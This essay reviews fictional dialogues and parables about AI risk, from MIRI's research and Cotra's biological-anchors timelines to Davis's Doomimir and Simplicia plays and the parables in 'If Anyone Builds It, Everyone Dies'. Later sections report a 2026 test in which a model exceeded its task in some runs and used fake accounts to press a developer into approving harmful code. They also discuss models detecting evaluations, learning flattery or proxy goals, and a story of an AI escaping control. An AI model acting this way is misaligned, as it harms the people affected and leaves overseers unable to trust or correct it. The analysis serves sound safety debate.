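Beth describes research that had been MIRI's main focus from 2013. By the time the dialogue came out, MIRI had moved most of its effort to newer work, begun in 2017, that involved much more engineering and sought a way to build, without relying on gradient descent, AI that people could align. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the newer work had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main project. He didn't know whether they had carried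 it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory behind the work was flawed.

Soares was talking about the work from 2017, not about tiling agents, and MIRI continued some of the older research on a smaller scale. One such project, infra-Bayesianism, is about how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you can consider. But in a 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and hoped for an international agreement to halt work on AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organization had changed its priorities because it had lost hope of solving alignment in time and had become relatively more hopeful about governments.

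MIRI didn't find an equivalent of Newton's calculus, which counts against the impression readers easily get from the dialogue that patient work on cannonballs leads to the Moon. MIRI's failure doesn't support Alfonso's plan to steer on the way, since a theory can be necessary and still take too long to find. Soares's three explanations also leave open whether MIRI was studying cannonballs or the aether.

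In the dialogue's terms, Beth has stopped counting on her mathematics and is asking governments to keep the rockets on the ground. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first look for ways to make humans smarter. Another staff member disagreed in a separate footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that MIRI should do more experiments.

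## When the invented opponent is a real organization: the 2021 dialogue on AI timelines

MIRI lost hope of solving alignment in time, but people disagree about how much time there is. In December 2021, soon after debating other researchers in written chats, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue attacking the best-known estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. One character is Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research and the foundation that commissioned the estimate. Unlike invented characters such as Alfonso and Mr. Topaz, Open Philanthropy's staff could object to how Yudkowsky portrayed them, and they did so before the end of the month.

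### Six guesses from biology

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted the estimate in 2020. She wanted to know when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that speeds up the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That would mean raising annual growth from 2–3% to 20–30%. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then worked out when somebody could afford them.

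Nobody knew the first number, so she took six guesses from biology, which she called anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives her figures:

| Anchor | Basis | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, for the 10<sup>9</sup> seconds it takes to grow up | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from tasks lasting minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
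| Medium horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting hours | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome holds | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>20</sup> animals doing 10<sup>5</sup> operations a second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

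Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

A dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> operations in 2020, so 10<sup>33</sup> of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. But Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also expected the biggest training budget to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. From these assumptions, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

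The highest anchor is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lowest. But if all three trends continue at the rates Cotra expected after 2025, the largest affordable training run grows about 2.5-fold a year, which closes a thousandfold gap in less than eight years. Even a large mistake about biology therefore moves the date by only a decade or two, and a mistake about the trends can matter just as much.

### Moravec and the twenty-watt brain

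The dialogue opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the retina to estimate that a human brain does 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and they did in 2008. Yudkowsky's invented Moravec concludes that human-level AI will also arrive in about 2010. He adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years.

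A character called Eliezer, who has Yudkowsky's opinions of 2021, replies that Moravec has graphed only one of three things he needs. Let H(t) be the computation available in year t, K(t) what people know about building minds, and R(K) the computation they need given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Moravec could extrapolate H, but he didn't know K or R. We can learn from the brain how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers with a different design might need far more or far less.

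Next, an anonymous person on the internet adds up all the computation in evolutionary history and gets about 10<sup>43</sup> operations. Eliezer replies that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use electricity so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and Eliezer expects them to use computation just as differently. He thinks Cotra makes the same mistake. She noticed that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, but she corrected this with another number from biology.

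Alexander illustrates the objection with his own allegory. A Victorian scientist wants to predict the first spaceship. Because the Moon travels through space, he asks when ships will be as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 meters long, ships double in length every 18 years, and he takes the Moon to be 350,000 meters across. Ships need about 10.8 doublings to reach that size, which gives 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers, and the Moon is ten times wider than the scientist assumes.

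The allegory differs from AI in an important way, because longer ships don't fly higher, while AI models had been improving steadily as developers trained them with more computation. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, answered the 20-watt argument in much the same way in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He wrote that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI got better whenever it used more power, and if machines had acquired insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level. He thought computation did behave roughly like this.

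Computer chess offers some support to both sides. According to Alexander, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important in that comparison. But better software mattered more for reaching the level of 2015 programs, because the old programs barely improved when given more computation.

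Eliezer also mentions Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule, with a median close to 2050. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away and that several people had used her report to reach fifteen or less. This is a good answer to Platt's law, but it supports Yudkowsky's main argument, because a method that can yield either number doesn't constrain the date very much. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting about 2030. When Yudkowsky suggested that the intuition had come first, Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

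### What Open Philanthropy accepted and rejected

Karnofsky quoted many of the invented organization's lines and said which ones were wrong. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky had mostly argued against assumptions Cotra didn't make. She had written that if people could afford to build transformative AI by one known route in a given year, they might build it by then, through that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the anchors give a soft upper bound on the date, whether or not engineers take the route she described. Karnofsky had already defended the report on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with critics about most of its specific weaknesses.

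The defense only partly succeeds, because Cotra also listed reasons why AI might arrive later than her method implied, such as a shortage of training data, and so treated her result as a central estimate. She wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the 2020 probabilities had been roughly her own overall view. Yudkowsky was therefore entitled to treat 2050 as a forecast.

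| What the invented Open Philanthropy says | How the real side responded |
|---|---|
| It has a "Very Serious report," and its leaders take it very seriously | Rejected. Karnofsky called this misleading, since Cotra had posted a draft for comment as several Google Docs |
| Developers will train AGI by gradient descent, and the estimate depends on this | Rejected. Karnofsky quoted Cotra's discussion of other routes |
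| Moravec's date was obviously too early, perhaps because of wishful thinking | Rejected. Karnofsky thought the forecast was impressively good for 1988 |
| The calculation gives at least a soft upper bound | Accepted. Karnofsky said that this was close to his own argument |
| The median is 2050, with a wide range on both sides | Accepted as a summary of the report, though Karnofsky's own median was about 2060 |
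| Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali, another character | Accepted. Karnofsky noted the distinction himself |

The soft upper bound leads to the best exchange in the dialogue. The opponent makes the author's own character revise his position, which few invented opponents in this genre do. Eliezer doubts that anyone could reach human-level AI just by enlarging the language models of the day, and guesses that they would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. The invented Open Philanthropy replies that if he thinks the method might not work at all, he can't also say that it predictably gives too late a date. Eliezer admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He now says that the anchors are very weak evidence about the date, and that he expects AGI before 2050 for unrelated reasons.

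Karnofsky thought that something close to those language models would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further improvements. This disagreement mattered because the upper bound depends on it, but he complained that Yudkowsky had spent most of the dialogue on other things.

At another point, Yudkowsky didn't write the opponent's argument. Eliezer says that if algorithms improve as slowly as Cotra assumed, somebody with the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go using only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. The organization answers that its model fits the past very well. Eliezer asks how, and in place of a reply Yudkowsky inserts a note that he "cannot predict what they will say here." The note is honest, and it amounts to conceding that he couldn't pass an ideological Turing test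 on this point. But Eliezer then says he isn't convinced, which is odd because he hasn't heard the argument.

Cotra answered in a comment on the dialogue. She had imagined giving a large team of good researchers unlimited money and two to five years, and asked how much computation they would need to buy. The team could invent new methods in that time, so her assumption didn't imply that anyone could play Go with the methods of 2006. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more computation, but she didn't know how much more. This answers the Go example, but nobody can run the experiment that would measure the quantity she defined.

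Moravec may have more reason to complain than Open Philanthropy. Several readers went back to his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and found that he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computation for a humanlike machine before 2010, but a $1,000 computer to have enough only around 2030. One reader cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years," which would mean 2028. If these readers are right about what Moravec meant, Yudkowsky's leading example of a failed forecast could still come true.

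### Humbali's humility

Yudkowsky gave the weakest arguments to Chris Humbali, a character who keeps telling Eliezer to be more humble. Humbali argues that Eliezer concentrates his probabilities in the next few decades, while Open Philanthropy spreads its probabilities more widely. He says the wider spread expresses less confidence, so if Eliezer admits that he might be wrong, he should move toward the later date.

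Eliezer asks about someone whose median forecast for AGI is 50,000 years from now. That forecast is even more spread out, but it hardly seems humble. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, a median of 50,000 years would imply a probability of 2<sup>−1,000/50,000</sup>, or almost 99%, that nobody builds it in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that this sounds overconfident. The reply works because being unsure of a date isn't evidence that the true date is earlier or later.

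Yudkowsky says he had recently met an effective altruist who was offended that he hadn't moved toward Open Philanthropy's estimate. Humbali is therefore more a weak man than a straw man, at least when he makes this argument. Elsewhere Humbali suggests that we may have to simulate the brain one neurotransmitter at a time, and a "modern person" interrupts to call this an obvious straw argument. Moravec and Eliezer shout back that people really would say it.

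At the end, Eliezer assures Open Philanthropy that it doesn't argue like Humbali, but by then Humbali has defended Open Philanthropy's estimate through much of a very long text. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky got much of his rhetorical force by condescending to a deliberately stupid character, and that this helped him slip in a conclusion that would otherwise look weaker. Another commenter's first reaction was that such careful people were unlikely to have made such silly mistakes, so Yudkowsky was probably misdescribing them and his other claims deserved less trust. This commenter didn't endorse the half-formed argument and offered it only to explain an initial dislike of the dialogue.

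### The dates so far

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for calling AI transformative. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluded that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible."

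The biological estimates turned out to matter less than the trends in spending and algorithms. Cotra had roughly foreseen the boom in spending, including training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Her big mistake was about algorithmic progress, the part of the model she said she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study that found the computation needed for image recognition had halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. A commenter on her 2022 update had already asked about newer data suggesting a halving every year. Alexander cites later estimates that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a yearly improvement of about 30%.

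Alexander says the forecast was for combined growth in hardware, spending and algorithms of 3.6 times a year, but the real figure was 10.7. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Reaching Cotra's middle anchor of 10<sup>33</sup> from there takes 18 years at the forecast rate but just under 10 at the real one. Cotra's dates were later than this 18-year estimate because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, it gave 2030.

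Yudkowsky was wrong about some of the reasons, however. He expected a new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculation obsolete, and Alexander found no such change by February 2026. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September were far more capable than GPT-4. But developers had added new kinds of training by then, so they never tested Yudkowsky's guess about just enlarging the old models. Alexander still credits him with a good argument for an earlier date, which was that either the existing methods would succeed quickly or people would have decades to find better ones.

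Yudkowsky's own dates are harder to score because he refused to name a median in the dialogue and said only that his behavior implied one well before 2050. In 2017, he bet Bryan Caplan, the economist who proposed the ideological Turing test, at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and that bet is still open. Cotra's forecast isn't strictly refuted either, since the world economy isn't growing by anything like 20% a year. In December 2025, one commenter still expected AI to meet her definition in about 2045.

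That discussion began when Yudkowsky invited real opponents to answer him instead of inventing one. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he said that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had let long timelines and low estimates of the danger control their funding. He had been saying this in private and felt he owed them a chance to answer. One respondent thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, another posted the results of a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where eight people wrote down their median dates for AGI. The dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and their median was 2034.

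## Doomimir and Simplicia: dialogues that give the optimist a case

In his dialogue on timelines, Yudkowsky left his opponent's answer about Go blank because he couldn't predict it. Zack M. Davis, who later criticized Yudkowsky's 2025 dialogue about two machine constructors, argues more carefully for the side that usually loses. In three short plays, Doomimir Doomovitch, who expects AI to kill everyone, argues with Simplicia Optimistovna, who thinks ordinary engineering might prevent that. Her name recalls Galileo's Simplicio, and Doomimir talks down to her, but she is the one who cites experiments.

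### The actress and her lines

The first play, "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes: a Debate in One Act" (2023), is about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best large language model (LLM). Doomimir claims that people have made no progress on alignment and can't even make an AI corrigible. Simplicia objects by showing him a conversation in which she tells GPT-4 that she needs to shut it down to adjust its goals, and it replies that this is fine.

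Doomimir calls this role-play. With different instructions at the start of the conversation, GPT-4 would claim to be a cat or a rock. He asks Simplicia to imagine that people capture an alien and force it to act in a play. An intelligent alien could learn its English lines and dance steps. If the director wondered whether the alien was planning to rebel after the show, it wouldn't help for a stagehand to answer that its character is obedient in the script. The character stands for the helpful assistant that GPT-4 presents to its users, and the alien stands for whatever inside the model produces the assistant's words.

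Simplicia replies that the alien had goals before anyone captured her and learns her lines because she fears punishment, whereas GPT-4 started as random weights. The same difference weakened the puppy fable, but here a character points it out. A reader made the same complaint more bluntly, saying the analogy nearly assumes its conclusion.

Training could still have built an actress, so Simplicia also needs a reason to think it built something more like the character. Her reason is generalization, which means how a trained model behaves on inputs it wasn't trained on. Her favorite example is addition on a clock with 59 hours, where a sum of 59 or more starts again from zero. Researchers trained a small network on 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible problems, and it answered the rest correctly. There are 59<sup>696</sup> ways to answer the roughly 696 remaining problems, a number with more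 than 1,200 digits, and all of them agree with the training examples. Someone who only counted possibilities would therefore expect the network to answer with nonsense.

Researchers also worked out how the network does the addition. It arranges the numbers in a circle and, in one version, finds the point halfway between the two it has to add. On a clock, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 once you subtract any twelves. The halfway point of each pair lies on the line from 3 to 9, so that line gives the answer. Simplicia thinks larger models also tend to learn the simple rule behind their examples, rather than a rule that works only while people are watching.

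Near the end, Doomimir asks Simplicia whether she really wants to hand the future to an alien that behaved nicely in training. She thinks for a few seconds and answers, "Yes?" Doomimir concludes "We're hosed" after they agree that the AI community will have to work out which of them is right.

### Drunks, a con man and a coin

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia turns up at Doomimir's house because the actress still bothers her. The title's shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and AI researchers have a running joke comparing language models to them.

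Doomimir also argues that predicting what nice people say doesn't make you nice, just as predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia answers that she doesn't need the actress to be drunk, only to stay in character. Her reply is useful because it shifts the question from what the model really is to how long its behavior will last. She then asks what his view predicts about existing models.

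Doomimir says that his theory may predict nothing people could safely test. A con man may repay a $5 loan only because he hopes to borrow more. This is a fair warning, like the puppy fable's, but if Doomimir explains every repaid loan this way, no amount of good behavior can count as evidence against his theory.

Simplicia asks Doomimir to set deception aside and consider training that teaches the wrong thing. Developers trained a program to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, since with a powerful enough AI she would have to. It is probably his best question in the series, and she has no direct answer.

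Doomimir also argues that messier tasks, unlike arithmetic, don't have one correct solution, so a model trained on them will learn something odd that merely looks right. Simplicia's counterexample is two programs that represent English words as lists of numbers. Different teams wrote the programs and trained them on different text, and the lists look unrelated. But if you describe each word only by how similar it is to certain other words, the two programs' descriptions nearly match.

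Simplicia's weakest argument is about mistakes in the training data. Doomimir says that people who rate an AI's answers will make mistakes, and that the AI will learn to exploit them. She replies that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even if each correct label comes with twenty random ones. If the random labels are spread evenly, each of the ten digits gets two of them, so the correct digit has three labels out of 21, more than any other digit. But if raters consistently prefer flattery to the truth, most of the labels will favor flattery, and the same experiment suggests that the network will learn to flatter. Doomimir doesn't notice this. The play stops when the mail carrier rings the doorbell, just after he has promised her empirical evidence.

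### Breeding for X

*The Standard Analogy* (2024) begins a minute later. Doomimir offers human evolution as evidence, and Simplicia makes a face at the audience because she has been hearing about it for fifteen years.

Natural selection favored people who passed on more copies of their genes, by having children or helping relatives. But it made people want sweet food and sex rather than copies of their genes, and they have since invented ice cream and condoms. Doomimir concludes that nobody can assume "We train for X and get X." Even deliberate breeding can go wrong. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that stopped their neighbors from laying.

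Simplicia accepts all of this, which infuriates Doomimir. She thinks the farmers should have considered what they were really selecting for. She also thinks AI developers are in a much better position than evolution was, because they can supply billions of examples of exactly what they want, while evolution's only signal was which genes survived.

Doomimir objects that after showing a model those examples, developers immediately put it through reinforcement learning, with people's ratings of its answers as the reward. Simplicia says that the details make this safer than it sounds. Developers often have the training maximize the average of

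r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where r(y) is the rating of an answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π₀(y) is the probability before the ratings began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model comes to give one answer every time. If it used to give that answer half the time, the penalty is 0.7β, but if it used to give it once in a million times, the penalty is 13.8β. The model can therefore become more polite cheaply but pays heavily for behavior that was almost absent from the human text it learned from.

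This reassurance depends on reinforcement learning playing a small part in training, and it has held up less well than the rest of her case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents.

Doomimir finally quantifies his pessimism. If human survival requires getting 100 bits of the AI's goals right, only one goal in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, would work. He says a "trillion trillion trillionth," which would take about 120 bits. He thinks that making models act more like people might get a few of those bits right.

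But 100 bits isn't much. Choosing the right answers to the 696 leftover clock problems takes about 4,100 bits, and training found those answers without anyone specifying them. The number of bits matters less than whether the simplest behavior that fits the training is also the behavior people want. It is for addition, but nobody knows whether it is for an AI's goals.

Simplicia suggests that their crux may be how narrow the target is. She accepts the orthogonality thesis but thinks that a rough approximation of human values might preserve much of what people care about. Doomimir says he isn't interested in discussing it but agrees to carry on because it passes the time, and neither character wins the argument in this play either.

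### Complaints from both sides

Readers disagreed about which character Davis had treated unfairly. A moderator who recommended the first play thought both were partly straw men. Another, who recommended the third, called the series the kind of writing that justifies fictional dialogues, but found Doomimir a bit unfair to pessimists like themselves.

In the original script of the first play, a model gets stuck repeating itself, and Doomimir remarks that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A reader said that Davis wouldn't pass an ideological Turing test as a pessimist, and offered to bet that Yudkowsky or Soares would deny ever using the idea in that context. Davis deleted the phrase and kept the rest of the speech. The next year he argued that passing such tests is a niche concern, although this complaint had improved Doomimir's lines.

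One critic replied with another dialogue, whose optimist is named Simon Strawman. The critic objected that Simplicia never tries to shut GPT-4 down. She types a question about shutdown and gets an answer, whereas anyone who really wanted to stop the program would press a button. The critic thought a fairer test would let a model make plans and act on them, insert the information that the user is about to turn it off, and see what it does next. The critic expected such a system to cooperate but thought this would reveal little about more powerful ones. Someone else proposed giving the model a command that it believes will delete it, then telling it to use the command.

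A sharper criticism was that the actress analogy conflates a superintelligence with a superintelligent agent. The reader who made it saw no sign that the growing intelligence from GPT-2 to GPT-4 belonged to a hidden agent with plans, since it seemed to go directly into predicting text. This reader thought Simplicia conceded too much by agreeing that a superintelligence would eventually have goals that undermine its obedience. Others replied that companies would build agents anyway because they are so profitable. Companies did, as the Navier–Stokes run shows, but an agent need not hide a goal as the actress does.

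Another reader disliked both positions because they are about language models. These models learn their skills from people, so it is unsurprising that they also pick up decent behavior. An AI that discovered skills for itself, as game-playing programs do by playing against themselves, might not pick up that behavior.

One reader thought that by the third play Simplicia still hadn't grasped why her evidence doesn't persuade Doomimir. Doomimir believes that any sufficiently powerful mind must pursue goals, so he thinks a model that doesn't pursue them isn't powerful enough to worry about. The reader wanted Simplicia to ask whether the success of such models is evidence against that theory. The reader also complained that Doomimir should have said more about situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is in training. A model would need that knowledge to put on an act for its trainers.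 In a reply written in Simplicia's voice, she accepts that the theory holds in the long run but says AI may do a great deal of useful work before then. This is a more definite position than she takes in most of the plays.

### Nine runs out of 43

GPT-4 couldn't have done much damage by dropping its role. In a 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used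 fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

Simplicia could explain this the way she explained the coin, by saying that training taught the model to finish tasks but not where to stop. Doomimir could say that the obedient character was never in charge. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models knew they were being evaluated. This is the same dispute as the one about the actress, except that both organizations have test results to examine.

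More tests of the same kind may not settle it. A hypothetical model might misbehave in one run out of five whenever it doesn't detect that it is being tested. If it never detects tests, its chance of behaving well in all 43 runs is 0.8<sup>43</sup>, or less than one in ten thousand. If it detects 99% of tests and behaves well in those, its chance is 0.998<sup>43</sup>, or about 92%. A clean record would therefore nearly rule out a model that misbehaves this often and never detects tests, but would barely count against one that almost always detects them.

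Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues much as Simplicia does. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed very unlikely, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models and partly on its tests. Doomimir could cite the limitations it lists, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their behavior may change suddenly as they grow. The year before, Anthropic researcher evhub combined the two views in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), judging most current models to be "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones.

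In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's case on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that training had given them good goals or that safeguards would stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In March, METR (2026) had warned that awareness of being tested might weaken the results of an earlier assessment.

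The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. They found no actress, but their reason for thinking the risk low is close to one Doomimir gave in 2023, when he told Simplicia that people were still alive because existing systems lacked the key features of an intelligence greater than ours. That reason gets weaker as models improve, and according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had just raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low."

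## The parables in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Unlike Davis, who wrote his plays for people who already knew the arguments, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for newcomers, and they kept using parables. The book was a New York Times bestseller by the time Soares discussed it on a podcast later that month (Bateman and Soares, 2025, *Will AI Kill Us All?*), so its parables were probably the first about AI that many of its readers had encountered.

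### From parable to argument

Yudkowsky and Soares open most chapters with a parable, then give the argument in plain terms, and they end each chapter with a QR code for an online supplement. Chapters 7 to 9 are one long story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually causes human extinction.

One parable begins by asking readers to imagine the story, "though of course nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable," which makes it hard to mistake for evidence. Shakeel Hashim, reviewing the book in the newsletter Transformer, found such remarks needlessly self-referential, but he thought the parables often conveyed their point.

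S.K., a LessWrong commenter who defended the book line by line against its critics, summarized each chapter in a sentence or so. The first six come to roughly this:

1. Intelligence is what gives humans their special power.
2. Nobody understands an AI's workings well enough to know why it does one thing and not another.
3. A machine can steer the world toward an outcome without having any humanlike parts.
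4. Training gives an AI goals that match, at best, what the training rewarded, which may not be what its makers wanted.
5. Those goals are hard to predict and won't include human flourishing, so the AI will come into conflict with us.
6. The AI will win.

A parable about birds introduces step 5, and one about Aztec warriors introduces step 6.

### Birds that count stones

The intelligent birds in chapter 5 care a great deal that the number of stones in a nest is prime. They closely resemble Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters. The birds stand for humans, and the stones for human happiness and freedom. As in the pebble story, the reader understands the rule without caring about it, and so stands for the AI.

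Right after the parable, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most alien species wouldn't choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home, because there are so many other things to want. They say this is as easy to predict as that a lottery ticket will lose. They argue that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods likewise wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people.

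Around 1,000, about one number in seven is prime. A builder who never thinks about primes will sometimes use a prime number of stones, but the chance of doing so for a hundred houses in a row is about 1 in 10<sup>84</sup>. A builder who wants primes can get all hundred right by adding a few stones to each house or removing a few. The tiny probability therefore applies only when nobody is trying to hit the target, whereas AI developers are trying to hit theirs.

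Readers on LessWrong's *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread* made the same objection without the numbers, and one called the mistake a "random potshot" fallacy. The objection applies equally to the image of a Moon rocket launched in a random direction.

The parable of the birds can't show why aiming an AI at a goal may fail, because that depends on what training does to a mind. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this in chapter 4. Suppose training rewards an assistant when users respond cheerfully. The AI acquires mental machinery that pushes it toward cheerful responses, but it doesn't care about cheerfulness as such. Once it is smarter, it may invent something that satisfies the machinery better than any user could, much as people with a taste for sugar invented sweeteners without calories.

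The parable also shows only that the aliens wouldn't care about the birds' nests, and aliens who didn't care might leave them alone. In the rest of chapter 5, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who hope that an AI would find us useful, trade with us, keep us as pets or not care enough to kill us. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement, two of their central points are that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. The second point matters a lot because even very slight concern might be enough to save us. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that could use all of them would give up only about a hundred-billionth of its resources by leaving us the Sun.

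Hashim asked why humans keep monkeys around if superior minds get rid of inferior ones. A commenter replied that people have unintentionally endangered more than half of primate species by taking their forests for lumber and farmland. This example supports the claim about indifference better than the parable about birds does, because it really happened.

The parable of the birds illustrates well that anyone's own tastes look normal from the inside, but not every reader absorbed that lesson. A disappointed reviewer asked in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* why AIs should have bizarre preferences when nearly all living things have "extremely normal" ones, such as our liking for ice cream. A commenter replied in one plain sentence that the reviewer had this backwards: we call ice cream normal only because we like it. A bird in the parable could say the same about prime numbers.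 The reviewer thanked the commenter and, though unmoved by the parable, retreated to the more modest claim that our tastes are a little odd but not extraordinarily alien, since nobody spends a whole life eating as much sugar as possible.

### Aztecs who have never seen a gun

In the parable in Chapter 6, "We'd Lose," the Aztec warriors stand for us, the Spaniards for a superintelligence, and their guns for whatever technology we can't foresee. The parable can serve as a reply to people like those Critch met, who want to hear exactly how AI would go wrong. An Aztec who had never heard of guns couldn't have said how the Spaniards would win either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible."

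The warrior's speech is a good reply to someone who won't worry until they're told exactly how an attack would happen. It is less useful for deciding how much to worry, because a warrior could give the same speech about strangers who turned out to be unarmed.

The Spaniards also brought guns that other people had already invented and made. An AI would start out inside a computer and would have to design its weapons and get somebody to build them. The parable can't help answer three of the questions that *Resources for Chapter 6* lists as answered in the book: how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether the imagined technology is physically possible, and how long an AI would need to gain a decisive advantage.

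The real conquest was also more complicated. According to Kokotajlo (2020), Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 16 cannons for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, but he also had 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Smallpox had already killed many people on every side, and it may have mattered more than the guns. Later the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

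The conquest is therefore a poor example of victory through unimaginable technology. It suggests that a small, capable group can win by recruiting people who have quarrels of their own. That is arguably a more worrying precedent for AI than the parable, and it is easier for readers to picture than a weapon nobody has thought of.

### Opponents from 2008

Collier calls herself a rationalist and worries about superintelligent AI, but in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, she considers the book a step backward. She points out that people in 2008 were already raising every objection the book answers in chapter 5, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "shadowboxing against opponents they've been bored of for decades." She finds some of their answers good, but says the book barely answers the many safety researchers who now expect AI to improve in fairly small steps, so that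 developers can learn from each system before they build the next. If she is right, the skeptic Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is now a weak man, a real opponent but not the strongest one.

The disappointed reviewer listed some questions a more up-to-date skeptic would ask. Today's AI systems seem fairly well aligned, so why would that change as they improve? Why would training on people's ratings stop working? And if a system did become badly misaligned, wouldn't somebody notice before it could kill everyone?

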